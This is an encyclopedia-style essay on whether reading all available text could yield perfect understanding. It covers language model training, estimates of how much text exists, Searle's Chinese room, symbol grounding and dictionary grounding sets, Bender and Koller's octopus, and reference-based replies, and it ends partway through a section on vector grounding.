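# Whether reading all text could give perfect understanding, and what acting in the world adds

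## The available text, the systems that read it and the meanings of understanding

Whether reading alone could lead to a perfect understanding of everything is a question in the philosophy of knowledge and of language. It concerns an imagined reader who has read every available document but done nothing else, and what that reader would lack compared with a person who acts in the world. For most of its history this was a thought experiment, because nobody could read more than a small fraction of what libraries hold. It now also applies to language models, the neural networks behind today's chat systems and AI agents. These models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and the largest have been trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes.

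The doubt about whether reading alone gives understanding is much older than machines that read. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of the Egyptian god Theuth, who presents his invention of writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. In Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation, Thamus replies that people who read a great deal without a teacher will "seem to know many things, when they are for the most part ignorant". R. Hackforth's translation is stronger: "for the most part they know nothing". Socrates adds that written words cannot answer questions, because they stay the same however often one asks, and that writing is useful only to remind someone who already knows the subject.

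Chat systems can now answer questions about what they have read, so Socrates' complaint that writing cannot answer questions is dated. His other complaint, that writing can only remind readers of what they already know, remains relevant. If he is right, reading requires an acquaintance with things that reading cannot supply, and someone who had only ever read would have nothing to be reminded of.

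### How a language model learns

To process the sentence "Salt melts the ice on the road", a program first cuts it into tokens, the units that the model works with. Common words are usually one token each, and rarer words break into several. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens for its models. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (7,168 of them in the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 61 in this model, and in each layer a token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the vector for the second "the" depends on "salt" and "ice" as well as on "the".

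From that last vector the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Suppose it gives "road" a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over "path", "driveway", "windscreen" and so on. If the next token in the document is "road", the error is the negative logarithm of 0.2, about 1.6. The error would have been only about 0.1 if the network had given "road" a probability of 0.9, but 6.9 if it had given it 0.001. The training program then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each adjustable number in the network would have reduced the error, and shifts the number slightly in that direction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion of these numbers. It trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, which means at least about 350,000 rounds of adjustment.

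This procedure measures only the probability the model gave to the token that came next, not whether the model has the right idea about salt. But a network that has to predict trillions of tokens from all kinds of documents will do better if its vectors reflect how words are related, for instance if "ice" and "snow" end up near each other, and better still if they reflect something of how ice behaves. The dispute is about how much of that behavior the vectors reflect, and whether the result counts as understanding.

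Leading models of 2026 take in more than text. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download, accepts images as well as text, according to NVIDIA's (2026) published description of the model. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that Moonshot made an earlier version by further training its language model Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. The term "language model" has broadened as a result. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use it for systems that process images, computer code and commands to other programs, and they note where they mean language only.

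In reinforcement learning, a system attempts tasks and developers adjust it according to how well the attempts turn out. After training the model on text, DeepSeek's engineers trained separate versions of it for mathematics, coding, work as an agent and following instructions. Each version attempted tasks and received scores, the training program made high-scoring behaviour more probable, and the engineers then merged the versions into one model. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a similar stage in which the model improved by interacting with real and synthetic environments. The scores in this kind of training show how the system's own attempts went, which no document written beforehand could have contained.

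So the successes of current systems do not show what text can do alone. When one of them solves a physics problem, its ability may come from text, pictures or practice. Evidence about reading alone has to come from controlled studies of text-only models, ideally compared with models that differ only in their access to images or to action. Text-only models are still fairly easy to obtain, because some developers add other kinds of data late in training. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), for example, describes a first stage of training on text alone and a second that adds vision and sound, so a copy saved between the two would have learned only from text.

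### How much text there is

Nobody can count the web because it changes during the count, so the usual stand-in is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has copied public web pages since 2008. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examined every crawl the archive published from January 2019 to August 2026. These contained 194.9 billion page captures, and the study recovered a usable amount of text (at least 500 characters) from 58% of those captures. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the whole archive at more than 300 billion pages and probably over 100 trillion tokens.

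The most careful estimate of the total comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024). For the indexed web, the part that search engines list, they multiplied the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index by an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, then divided by about 4 bytes per token. That gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. When they let each figure vary over its plausible range, the median was 510 trillion. For the whole web, including closed platforms, they estimated how much text internet users upload each year and added up the years.

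The table compares these estimates with the training sets of some well-known models and one large collection of books. The figures for Meta's two Llama models come from *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). The figures for the books come from *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), which describes about a million digitised volumes from Harvard's library.

| Body of text | Trillions of tokens | Source |
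|---|---|---|
| Harvard's digitised books | 0.24 | *Institutional Books 1.0* |
| Llama 2 training set (2023) | 1.8 | *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* |
| Llama 3 training set (2024) | 15.6 | *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro training set (2026) | 33 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Common Crawl | 130 (range 100 to 260) | Villalobos and colleagues |
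| Indexed web | 510 (range 130 to 2,100) | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Whole web, closed platforms included | 3,100 (range 1,900 to 5,200) | Villalobos and colleagues |

An English token is about 0.8 of a word, so 33 trillion tokens are about 26 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 200,000 years to read them. The comparison between rows is rough because developers split text into tokens differently. The Korean-oriented model in *Motif 3* (2026) uses tokens that can span several words, and its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any other tokenizer the paper compares.

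By these figures DeepSeek-V4-Pro has read about a quarter of Common Crawl and about 1% of the whole web. Much of the web is duplicate pages, templates and junk, so the unread part is less valuable than its size suggests. Villalobos and colleagues think that developers can train on between 10% and 40% of what remains after removing duplicates without much loss of performance. Language models also produce a growing share of the web, and DeepSeek filters out machine-generated pages in bulk. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and critic of reliance on text, put nearly all the public text on the internet at 20 to 30 trillion tokens in an interview that Yang Liang (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet DoNews. That is far below the estimate for the indexed web and looks more like the amount worth keeping from Common Crawl. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in a summary for the research group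 Epoch AI, set the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens, allowing for reading good text several times, and expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

Public text is also only part of what people have written. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login, including much of social media. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed content platforms and private messaging services each hold on the order of a thousand trillion tokens, which developers could not use without gravely violating the privacy of the people who wrote them. The US National Archives (2026) hold 13.5 billion pieces of paper and have put about 500 million digitised pages in their catalogue, less than 4% if each piece counts as one page. Even those pages are only images until a person or program transcribes them. Many languages have no writing system at all, as the computer scientist Kennington (2026)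 points out in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

None of this settles whether reading all text could, in principle, give perfect understanding. Even a reader who had every private letter, every document in the archives and a transcript of every recorded conversation would lack what people know but never put into words. The reader might also lack other things that more text would not supply.

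### Five things that people call understanding

The sentence "salt melts ice" can illustrate the different meanings of understanding. Someone may simply know that it is true. Facts like this are the easiest kind of knowledge to get from text, and a reader of everything would know an enormous number of them.

Knowing why salt melts ice is more demanding. Dissolved salt lowers the temperature at which water freezes, and a person who grasps this can answer questions about cases they have never met. For example, they can work out that ordinary salt will not help on a road at minus 30 degrees, because even the strongest brine freezes at about minus 21. Sugar would work, but poorly, because a kilo of it puts far fewer particles into the water than a kilo of salt. Answering such what-if questions is a good test of this kind of understanding, provided that the answers are not already in some document,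 which is hard to rule out for a reader of everything.

Understanding can also mean knowing what words are about. Philosophers use the term reference for the relation between a word and the thing it stands for, such as between "ice" and the cold, slippery stuff. Kennington likes to ask students what "red" means. They say that it is a colour, or give a wavelength, but neither answer describes what a small child who can pick out the red things in a room has learned. The students know what "red" refers to but cannot put it into a definition. It is an open question whether someone could know all the definitions without knowing what the words refer to.

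Knowing how is the ability to do something, such as grit a road evenly from a moving lorry or cross an icy car park without falling. People often have this ability without knowing the relevant facts, as when a child who has never heard of friction skates well, and knowing the facts doesn't guarantee the ability. The last kind is knowing what an experience is like, such as the sting of ice held in a bare hand. Some philosophers doubt that this is a separate piece of knowledge, but most people would name it first if asked what a life spent only reading would miss.

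### What "everything perfectly" would require

The phrase hides four demands, and a reader could meet some of them while failing others.

Completeness means that nothing knowable is missing, so a perfect reader would also need a perfect memory. DeepSeek's own tests show that reading a text does not guarantee retaining what it says. The company trained two models on nearly the same amount of text, 32 trillion tokens for the smaller and 33 trillion for the larger, apparently from the same corpus. Before any further training, the larger model correctly answered 55% of the questions in a test of short factual knowledge, and the smaller one 30%. Most of that gap must come from the size of the network, since the training text hardly differed.

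Truth means that nothing the reader believes is false. It can conflict with completeness, since the reader could avoid every error by believing nothing, and believing every sentence ever written would mean believing many contradictions. Documents disagree, and some mistakes appear in print far more often than their corrections, so the reader has to sort true claims from false ones. The question is whether it could do so by checking documents only against other documents. Truth also depends on reference, because a sentence is true or false of something. A reader that didn't know what "ice" refers to would have a string of words but no belief about ice.

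The demand for explanation is that the reader knows why things are so, meaning it can say what would happen if they were different. The demand for use is that it can do something with what it knows, in a particular place, with whatever happens to be there. A surgeon who had read everything about appendicitis but could not take out an appendix would meet the first three demands for appendicitis and fail the demand for use. What an experience is like falls under completeness, if it is something that can be known at all.

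### Three views and a survey

Views on the question fall roughly into three camps. The first holds that symbols alone carry no meaning, so a system trained only on text understands nothing, however well it writes. The second holds that text is enough for meaning, either because a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other words or because text carries traces of the world that produced it. The third holds that understanding comes from perceiving and acting. LeCun, who belongs to this camp, often argues that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text.

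In May and June 2022, before chat systems became famous, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on the computer processing of language for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed, and 67% agreed when the statement was about a model that also had images or data from sensors and motors. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands, so some respondents evidently believed that a model could learn to understand language from text alone even though such tests could not measure its understanding.

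The survey recorded opinion at one point in time, from a skewed sample. The 327 active researchers who responded were about 5% of those eligible, and Americans were heavily overrepresented. This matters because 61% of respondents in the United States agreed with the text-only statement, against 31% in Europe. The statement was also only about understanding in "some non-trivial sense", which is far short of understanding everything perfectly. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to answer by whatever definition they thought the field should use. Many complained about this in the comments, but no more than 5% called the question ill-posed.

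## The case that symbols alone carry no meaning

Nearly half of the researchers who took a side in that survey denied that a model trained only on text could understand language in any non-trivial sense. The best-known argument for their position predates such models by decades. The American philosopher John Searle made it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), in response to programs that answered questions about short stories.

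### The Chinese room

Roger Schank's group at Yale had written these programs. In one story of the kind they handled, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. People who hear the story will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although nobody told them so. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", a description of what normally happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle called this view strong AI. He did not object to weak AI, the view that programs are useful tools for studying the mind.

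His test was to imagine doing the program's job himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. A third batch follows, with more English rules that tell him which characters to hand back. He can identify the characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, and the third questions. They call the rules a program, and they call what he hands back answers.

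Eventually the rules become so good, and Searle follows them so well, that nobody outside the room can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he knows what those stories are about. He doesn't know that there is a hamburger in the Chinese story, even though he has done everything the computer does. Searle concludes that if he can run the program without understanding Chinese, then no computer understands Chinese just by running it.

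The argument assumes from the start that the machine performs perfectly, so nothing a chat system says can count against it. It also applies to modern language models, even though nobody wrote their rules by hand. A person with paper and enough time could do the multiplications and additions that produce the next token, even if each token took centuries, and would learn nothing about the subject of the conversation.

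In 1984 Searle put the argument into premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal: they operate on symbols according to their shape (syntax).
2. Human minds have contents: thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax is not the same thing as semantics, and is not enough to produce it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves are not enough to produce minds.

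Searle uses the room to support the third premise. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied the argument: recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, and so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. His point is that a running computer, unlike a program that is only written down, is a physical thing with causes and effects. Searle had already considered this point, and argued that the same program can run on silicon, on water pipes or on a man with a rule book, so whatever the silicon contributes does not come from the program. But a recipe produces a crumbly cake in either a gas or an electric oven, and defenders of strong AI think a program may likewise produce understanding on different hardware.

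### Three replies

The most common reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stacks of characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which characters meant "hamburger". Searle adds that the reply would imply that too many things understand, including stomachs, since they can also be described as processing information.

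Searle's argument is weakest where it moves from "the man does not understand" to "nothing in the man understands". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to this step by the philosopher David Cole. If the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not describe Searle. If anyone understands the questions, it is a second person, created by the running program, with different beliefs and memories. Searle's ignorance of Chinese is not evidence about that person. The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks Searle never adequately answered this objection, while the physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that such disembodied understanding could exist. Cole's objection shows a gap in Searle's argument but leaves open whether there is a second person. The only sign of one is the good answers, and the two sides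 disagree about whether good answers are a sign of understanding.

Schank's colleagues at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot, with a camera to see hamburgers and arms to pick them up. Searle first notes that this gives up the original claim, because it makes understanding depend on causal relations with the outside world as well as on symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms. He knows neither fact, so the camera only gives him more Chinese characters to process.

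Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the view that thinking is computation, objected that a little man passing notes is obviously the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world, but this doesn't show that every link is wrong. He admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was. Since then, many philosophers have come to believe that thoughts are about things partly because of causal connections to them, so the robot reply has more support than it had in 1980. But those who make the reply agree that a computer with access only to text does not know what the words mean.

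In the brain-simulator reply, a program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain while that person understands a story. Proponents argue that if the speaker understands the story, the program must too. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes and has the man follow rules for opening and closing the valves. The right Chinese answers come out, but Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but lacks real brain tissue's power to cause mental states, which is what matters.

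By this point Searle has changed the basis of the argument. In the original room he could report from the inside that he understood nothing. Nobody can give such a report for the pipes, so he has to rely on an intuition that plumbing could not understand. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared this to a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be an electromagnetic wave. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would talk exactly as before, yet on Searle's view would at some point stop meaning anything by it. It is hard to believe the person would not notice, but that too is an intuition, and the debate has not got much further.

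Searle held that symbols alone carry no meaning, but his view also counts against the idea that acting in the world would supply it. If he is right, a computer would gain no understanding from a camera and a pair of arms, because it would still lack a brain or something with a brain's causal powers. He allowed that a machine could have such powers, since he regarded people as machines, but he thought that no machine could get them just by running a program.

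### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Another version of the problem holds that the missing element is contact with the world. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters leads only to other strings, so the learner never finds out what any of them is about. The task is difficult but may be possible for someone who already speaks another language. Codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts, but they already knew a language and a good deal about the world. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for someone learning a first language this way. He adds in a footnote that it would be just as impossible with the whole of Chinese literature, which puts his learner in the position of the imagined reader of everything.

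*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) describes the symbol grounding problem as the question of how a system can acquire meaning for its symbols if the part that manipulates them responds only to their form. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) identifies two differences between Searle and Harnad. Searle aimed his argument at neural networks as well as programs that follow explicit rules, while Harnad was writing only about those programs. Harnad also thought, unlike Searle, that the problem had a solution.

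The solution begins with two things people can do when they see horses. They can tell that two horses look different, and how different, by comparing the images. They can also tell that both are horses and that the animal beside them is a mule. This takes more than comparison, because the shapes that horses and mules cast on the eye blend into one another, and the learner has to find out which features separate them. One way is to try sorting the animals and get corrected. A learner who has done this has a detector for horses, which causally connects the horses, through the eyes, to the word. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn such detectors.

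The remaining words can get their connection to the world through definitions. If a person has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way, then "a zebra is a horse with stripes" is enough for them to recognise a zebra the first time they see one. The same definition would not explain "zebra" to someone who had never connected "horse" or "stripes" to anything.

Harnad's reason for thinking there was a symbol grounding problem applies fully to text-only language models, even though his definition of the problem excludes them. He wrote in 1990 that neural networks, which include language models, are not subject to the problem because they are not symbol systems. But the networks he had in mind received images, or something like them. A text-only model receives numbers that stand for tokens, and the number for "horse" is no more like a horse than the Chinese character is.

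### How many words a learner must ground

Harnad and his colleagues later asked how many words a person would need to learn from the world before they could learn the rest from a dictionary. Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008), in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, illustrate their method with a dictionary of 15 words. It defines "dark" as "not light", "good" as "not bad", "eatable" as "good", "fruit" as "eatable thing", "color" as "dark or light", "red" as "dark color" and "apple" as "red fruit".

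Suppose a learner already knows "bad", "light", "not" and "thing". The first pass through the dictionary adds "dark" and "good", because the learner knows every word in their definitions. The second pass adds "eatable" and the third adds "fruit". The learner then gets stuck, because the definition of "color" contains "or", which the dictionary defines as "or". A learner who also starts with "or" can learn all 15 words.

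Suppose a learner starts with a set of known words and can learn any word whose definition uses only words they already know. If they can eventually learn the whole dictionary this way, the starting set is a grounding set. A set is a grounding set exactly when it contains at least one word from every circle of definitions. If "good" is defined as "not bad" and "bad" as "not good", a learner who knows neither word can never learn either from the definitions. If every circle contains a known word, the learner can always read the definition of at least one remaining unknown word, until none are left. Finding the smallest grounding set is a hard computing problem, and no known method is fast on every dictionary.

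Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, analyzed four English dictionaries. They first removed the words that no definition uses, then the words used only to define those they had removed, and repeated this until no more could be removed. The remaining words, which they called the kernel, make up about a tenth of a dictionary and are enough to define all the others. The kernel contains much smaller grounding sets, which are sets of words that are also enough to define the rest.

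| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set | Share of words analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 | 1.5% |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 | 1.5% |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 | 1.3% |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 | 1.5% |

The figures for the two larger dictionaries are only close to the minimum, because the computers had not found the exact minimum after several days. The study also took some large shortcuts: it used only the first meaning of each word, left out grammatical words such as "if" and "of", and ignored the order of words in definitions. Each dictionary has a vast number of different smallest sets, so no single list of words is the basic one.

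If these numbers are roughly right, someone could teach the imagined reader about a thousand words by showing it things, and it could in principle learn the rest from the dictionary. By the 1990 account, a neural network that learned to sort photographs into a thousand well-chosen categories would have much of what the reader lacks, and multimodal models can sort them into far more. Until someone teaches the reader those thousand words, though, it understands none of the dictionary, rather than 98% or 99% of it, because every definition eventually leads back to a word it has not connected to anything.

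The numbers also make the learner's task look easier than it is. In the toy dictionary, "tomato" and "apple" have the same definition, "red fruit", so a learner who knows the five starting words can define both but cannot tell a tomato from an apple. Real dictionaries have better definitions, but Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues say that definitions are approximate. They also set aside words for sensations, such as "ochre" and "acetic", which they think a person has to learn by seeing or smelling.

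Some of the starting words, which a learner would have to ground first, may be hard to teach by pointing. Blondin Massé and colleagues had guessed that the starting words would be more concrete than other words and that children would learn them earlier. Children do learn the kernel's words earlier, on average. But about three-quarters of the kernel is a tightly connected core, whose words are no more concrete than the 90% of the dictionary outside the kernel, and every smallest grounding set includes words from that core.

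### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as the marks and sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what people use them to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. A system given only forms has one side of this relation, and Bender and Koller argue that it cannot work out the other.

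They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and can message each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It cannot see the islands and at first knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns. After a long time, it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A writes. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

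If A and B had mostly exchanged small talk about their days, the octopus can keep pretending to be B. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building one and asks how B's turned out. The octopus can't build the catapult because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But it can reply with general praise, as B used to do with similar messages, and A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller say that A supplies all the meaning in that reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller say that A would now find the octopus out, if A survived. They tried a similar request on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019, and it produced nothing that would have helped A.

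The story makes a claim about meaning, which is that a learner who sees only form cannot know what words refer to. It also predicts that this ignorance will show in the learner's behaviour when someone needs help with a new physical problem. One could accept either without the other. Searle made only a claim about meaning, since he assumed the answers would be perfect.

The prediction has not held up as a forecast about language models. Text-only chat systems answer the bear question with usable advice about backing away, looking large and sharpening the sticks or lashing them together. They can also comment on the design of a catapult in some detail. These answers don't show that the octopus would have passed, because it had only two people's messages to learn from, while the models have learned from a great deal of text about bears, spears and siege engines. But Bender and Koller said the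 octopus would fail because it could not connect words to things, not because it had read too little, and a text-only model has the same handicap however much it has read.

The claim about meaning survives, but with less support. The octopus was supposed to give itself away, which would have been independent evidence that it lacked something. It is also harder to argue that A supplies all the meaning. A can read meaning into "great job", but whether a sharpened stick keeps off a bear doesn't depend on how generously A interprets the message. The octopus still can't pick the coconut out of a row of objects, and a text-only model can't either, because it has no way to look at them. Whether that also shows that its word "coconut" refers to nothing depends on the theory of reference.

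A chat system's statements about whether it understands language are not much evidence either way, because they reflect what its developers trained it to say and what people have written about such systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT readily explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger", and said that it understood English. When asked about Searle, it said that his argument applied to it and that it did not truly understand.

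### Meaning on loan

In 1990, Harnad described programs that could answer questions about a scene but then reveal that they did not "know" that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. He thought such blunders were a symptom of missing grounding and expected them to continue. In *Language writ large*, written largely as a conversation with GPT-4, Harnad (2025) says that the abilities of chat systems surprised him, but he has not changed his mind about whether they understand.

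Harnad's reason is that people must ground some words directly before they can ground others indirectly, through definitions. They ground words directly by dealing with the things the words refer to and finding out when they get them wrong. He argues that GPT-4 has no direct grounding and therefore no indirect grounding either, which leaves its definitions hanging from "verbal skyhooks". A person can still learn a new word from one of those definitions, as from a printed dictionary, because the person has already grounded the words in it.

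To explain how it manages, Harnad offers what he calls hunches about features of language that may only show up in enormous amounts of text. One is that the people who wrote the text had grounded their words, so the way they combined them already fits the world. Another is the circularity of definitions, which the dictionary studies measured. He also suggests that the overall arrangement of a very large number of sentences may come to resemble the things they describe, although single words do not. A further hunch is that neural networks may sharpen the boundaries between categories much as human perception does. These are proposals about where to look, and several could just as well support the opposite view. For example, if the arrangement of a large enough body of text resembles the world, a reader might be able to work out some of what the world is like from it.

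Harnad now proposes a test with two levels. The first, T2, is Turing's original test of whether a machine can converse so well that nobody can tell it from a person. The second, T3, also requires the machine to deal, as a person would, with the things it talks about. Harnad thinks Searle's argument works against T2 but not T3. A man can carry out any computation by hand, so he can take the place of a program that only converses, but he cannot turn himself into a camera or an arm by following rules. Searle would have said the man could still do all the computing between the camera and the arm. Harnad also holds that understanding feels like something, and he admits that nobody can explain why passing T3 would require that feeling.

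Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that the models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it, by working on text that people have already grounded. They compare two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. A person consults documents, interprets them, and can also check them against experience. A model turns the question into tokens and computes an output, which a person then interprets. No step on the model's route involves contact with the world. They say the model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, not that Paris is the capital of France.

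By the standard Floridi and colleagues set, a good answer contains only claims that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable documents. In symbols, P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), where h is the situation of the person asking. Any claim outside that set counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. In one of their examples, a shopping company's support chatbot correctly explained how to write some computer code, but it failed by their measure because nothing in the company's documents supported the answer. They conclude that hallucinations are built into language models, since a model with no access to Paris or Berlin cannot check where the Eiffel Tower is. But most people who know where the tower is have not gone to look either. They avoid the mistake by comparing sources, which a model can also do.

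The authors expect this objection. They reply that a person who has never been to Paris still belongs to a community in which some people have. That person can also give reasons for a claim and take responsibility for it. They think grounding is social as well as perceptual, and that a model has neither kind. Others hold that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which models plainly capture to some extent. The authors answer that human concepts have those relations only because people perceive, act and argue.

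Floridi and colleagues are less convincing on cameras and robots. They say that an image file is itself a representation, so a model that connects the word "Paris" to pixels still hasn't connected it to the city. They say much the same about a robot's sensor data, repeating Searle's answer to the robot reply. But human eyes also turn light into signals, and the brain has only those signals to work with. If processing signals rules out contact with the world, it seems to rule it out for people too, so they need to explain what an eye has that a camera lacks. Their answer is the rich, continuous experience that comes with human perception, but they admit that philosophers still dispute whether a machine with good enough senses and limbs could ground its own words.

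## The case that text is enough for meaning

Some opponents of Harnad, Bender and Koller deny that meaning depends mainly on a connection between words and things. Others accept that it does but argue that text supplies the connection because its writers had interacted with the world.

### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assumed, without showing, that reference was the key to meaning. Many meaningful words, such as "justice", refer to nothing anyone could point at. Nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine, yet people know what one is well enough to explain why it can't work. The "morning star" and the "evening star" are both the planet Venus, but people once thought they were different things, so the meaning of each name must include more than the planet.

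Even a word for an ordinary object can work this way. A country could issue postage stamps made of clear glass, or stamps too small to see, though most people picture a small piece of paper. Nobody has considered every possible stamp, so the known examples can't fix the word's meaning. Roughly, stamps are things that someone pays for and attaches to a letter, which then gets delivered. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because their idea of a stamp depended on their idea of payment. Philosophers call the part a concept plays in a person's thinking its conceptual role.

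The theory works best for logic. A symbol means "and" if it yields a true statement when it joins two true ones, and a false statement otherwise. That rule is the symbol's whole meaning, and a reader could learn it from text. Conceptual role also makes the circular definitions in Harnad's dictionary seem less of a problem. Physics relates force, mass and acceleration by the equation f = ma, and few people can say much about any of the three without mentioning the others, but their thoughts about force are not meaningless.

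Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. They accept that the octopus on the cable lacks another part of "coconut", which is what coconuts look like. In their view, meaning comes in degrees. "Water" meant something before anyone knew about hydrogen and oxygen, and it meant more afterwards.

These examples show that some words can have meaning without a referent, but not that all words could at once. People who understand these words have already connected many other words to the world. Someone who understands "perpetual motion machine" has seen machines and felt things move. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that even theories based on inference usually include links to perception and action, such as going from seeing a cat to saying "this is a cat". A reader with only text lacks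 these links, which hardly matters for understanding "and" but matters a good deal for "cat".

### Reference through other people

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen accept that meaning requires reference, but argue that reference is surprisingly easy to get. They ask the reader to imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same words in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved the theorem.

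Luke has never met Peano and has read only one sentence about him, which was wrong, but his message is still about Peano. If Luke's beliefs determined whom he was talking about, the name would refer to Gödel, the man who fits the description. It refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from people who had picked it up from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made this kind of account influential in the 1970s. In one of Putnam's examples, a person who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false when they call an elm a beech, because "beech" refers to whatever tree experts use it for.

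If a language model were trained on the sentence that Luke read, the same chain would link its word "Peano" to Peano. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, gives the example of her grandmother, Jean Pavlick. Almost none of the paper's readers have met her or seen a picture of her, but they can now refer to her because Pavlick knows her. Pavlick thinks a model reading the same page is as good a link in the chain as any of those readers.

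Whether text is enough depends on what it takes to join a community of speakers. Luke intends, at least implicitly, to use the name as others use it, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even this simple intention. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, suggest that a model's words could refer without it. A library's books refer to things although the library intends nothing, and a model's words may refer in a similar, derivative way because they come from words that already refer. On this account, even a crude program that picks each word based on which words followed the last few in its training text can produce a name that refers.

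Mandelkern and Linzen end with a man called Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is through a screen that shows text and lets him reply. He somehow learns to use it well, and one day he writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Most people would say he was talking about Peano. Izzy is a better comparison than Luke, who had seen many people before he read about Peano. But Izzy is also a human being who wants to get out, and it is hard to know how much the intuition depends on that.

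If the argument works, the imagined reader's word "ice" refers to ice, so the reader can have true or false beliefs about ice rather than about a string of words. But referring to something takes much less than understanding it, since Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke knows almost nothing about him. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts the chain but says it doesn't explain how a model uses a name, such as how it keeps Paris in France apart from Paris in Texas. To explain that, Rhee returns to the relations between words, which training converts into relations between numbers in the network.

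### A history of being useful

A chain of speakers explains how a model's words could refer to things. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask instead about the vectors inside the model. They set two conditions for an inner state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because it carried that information.

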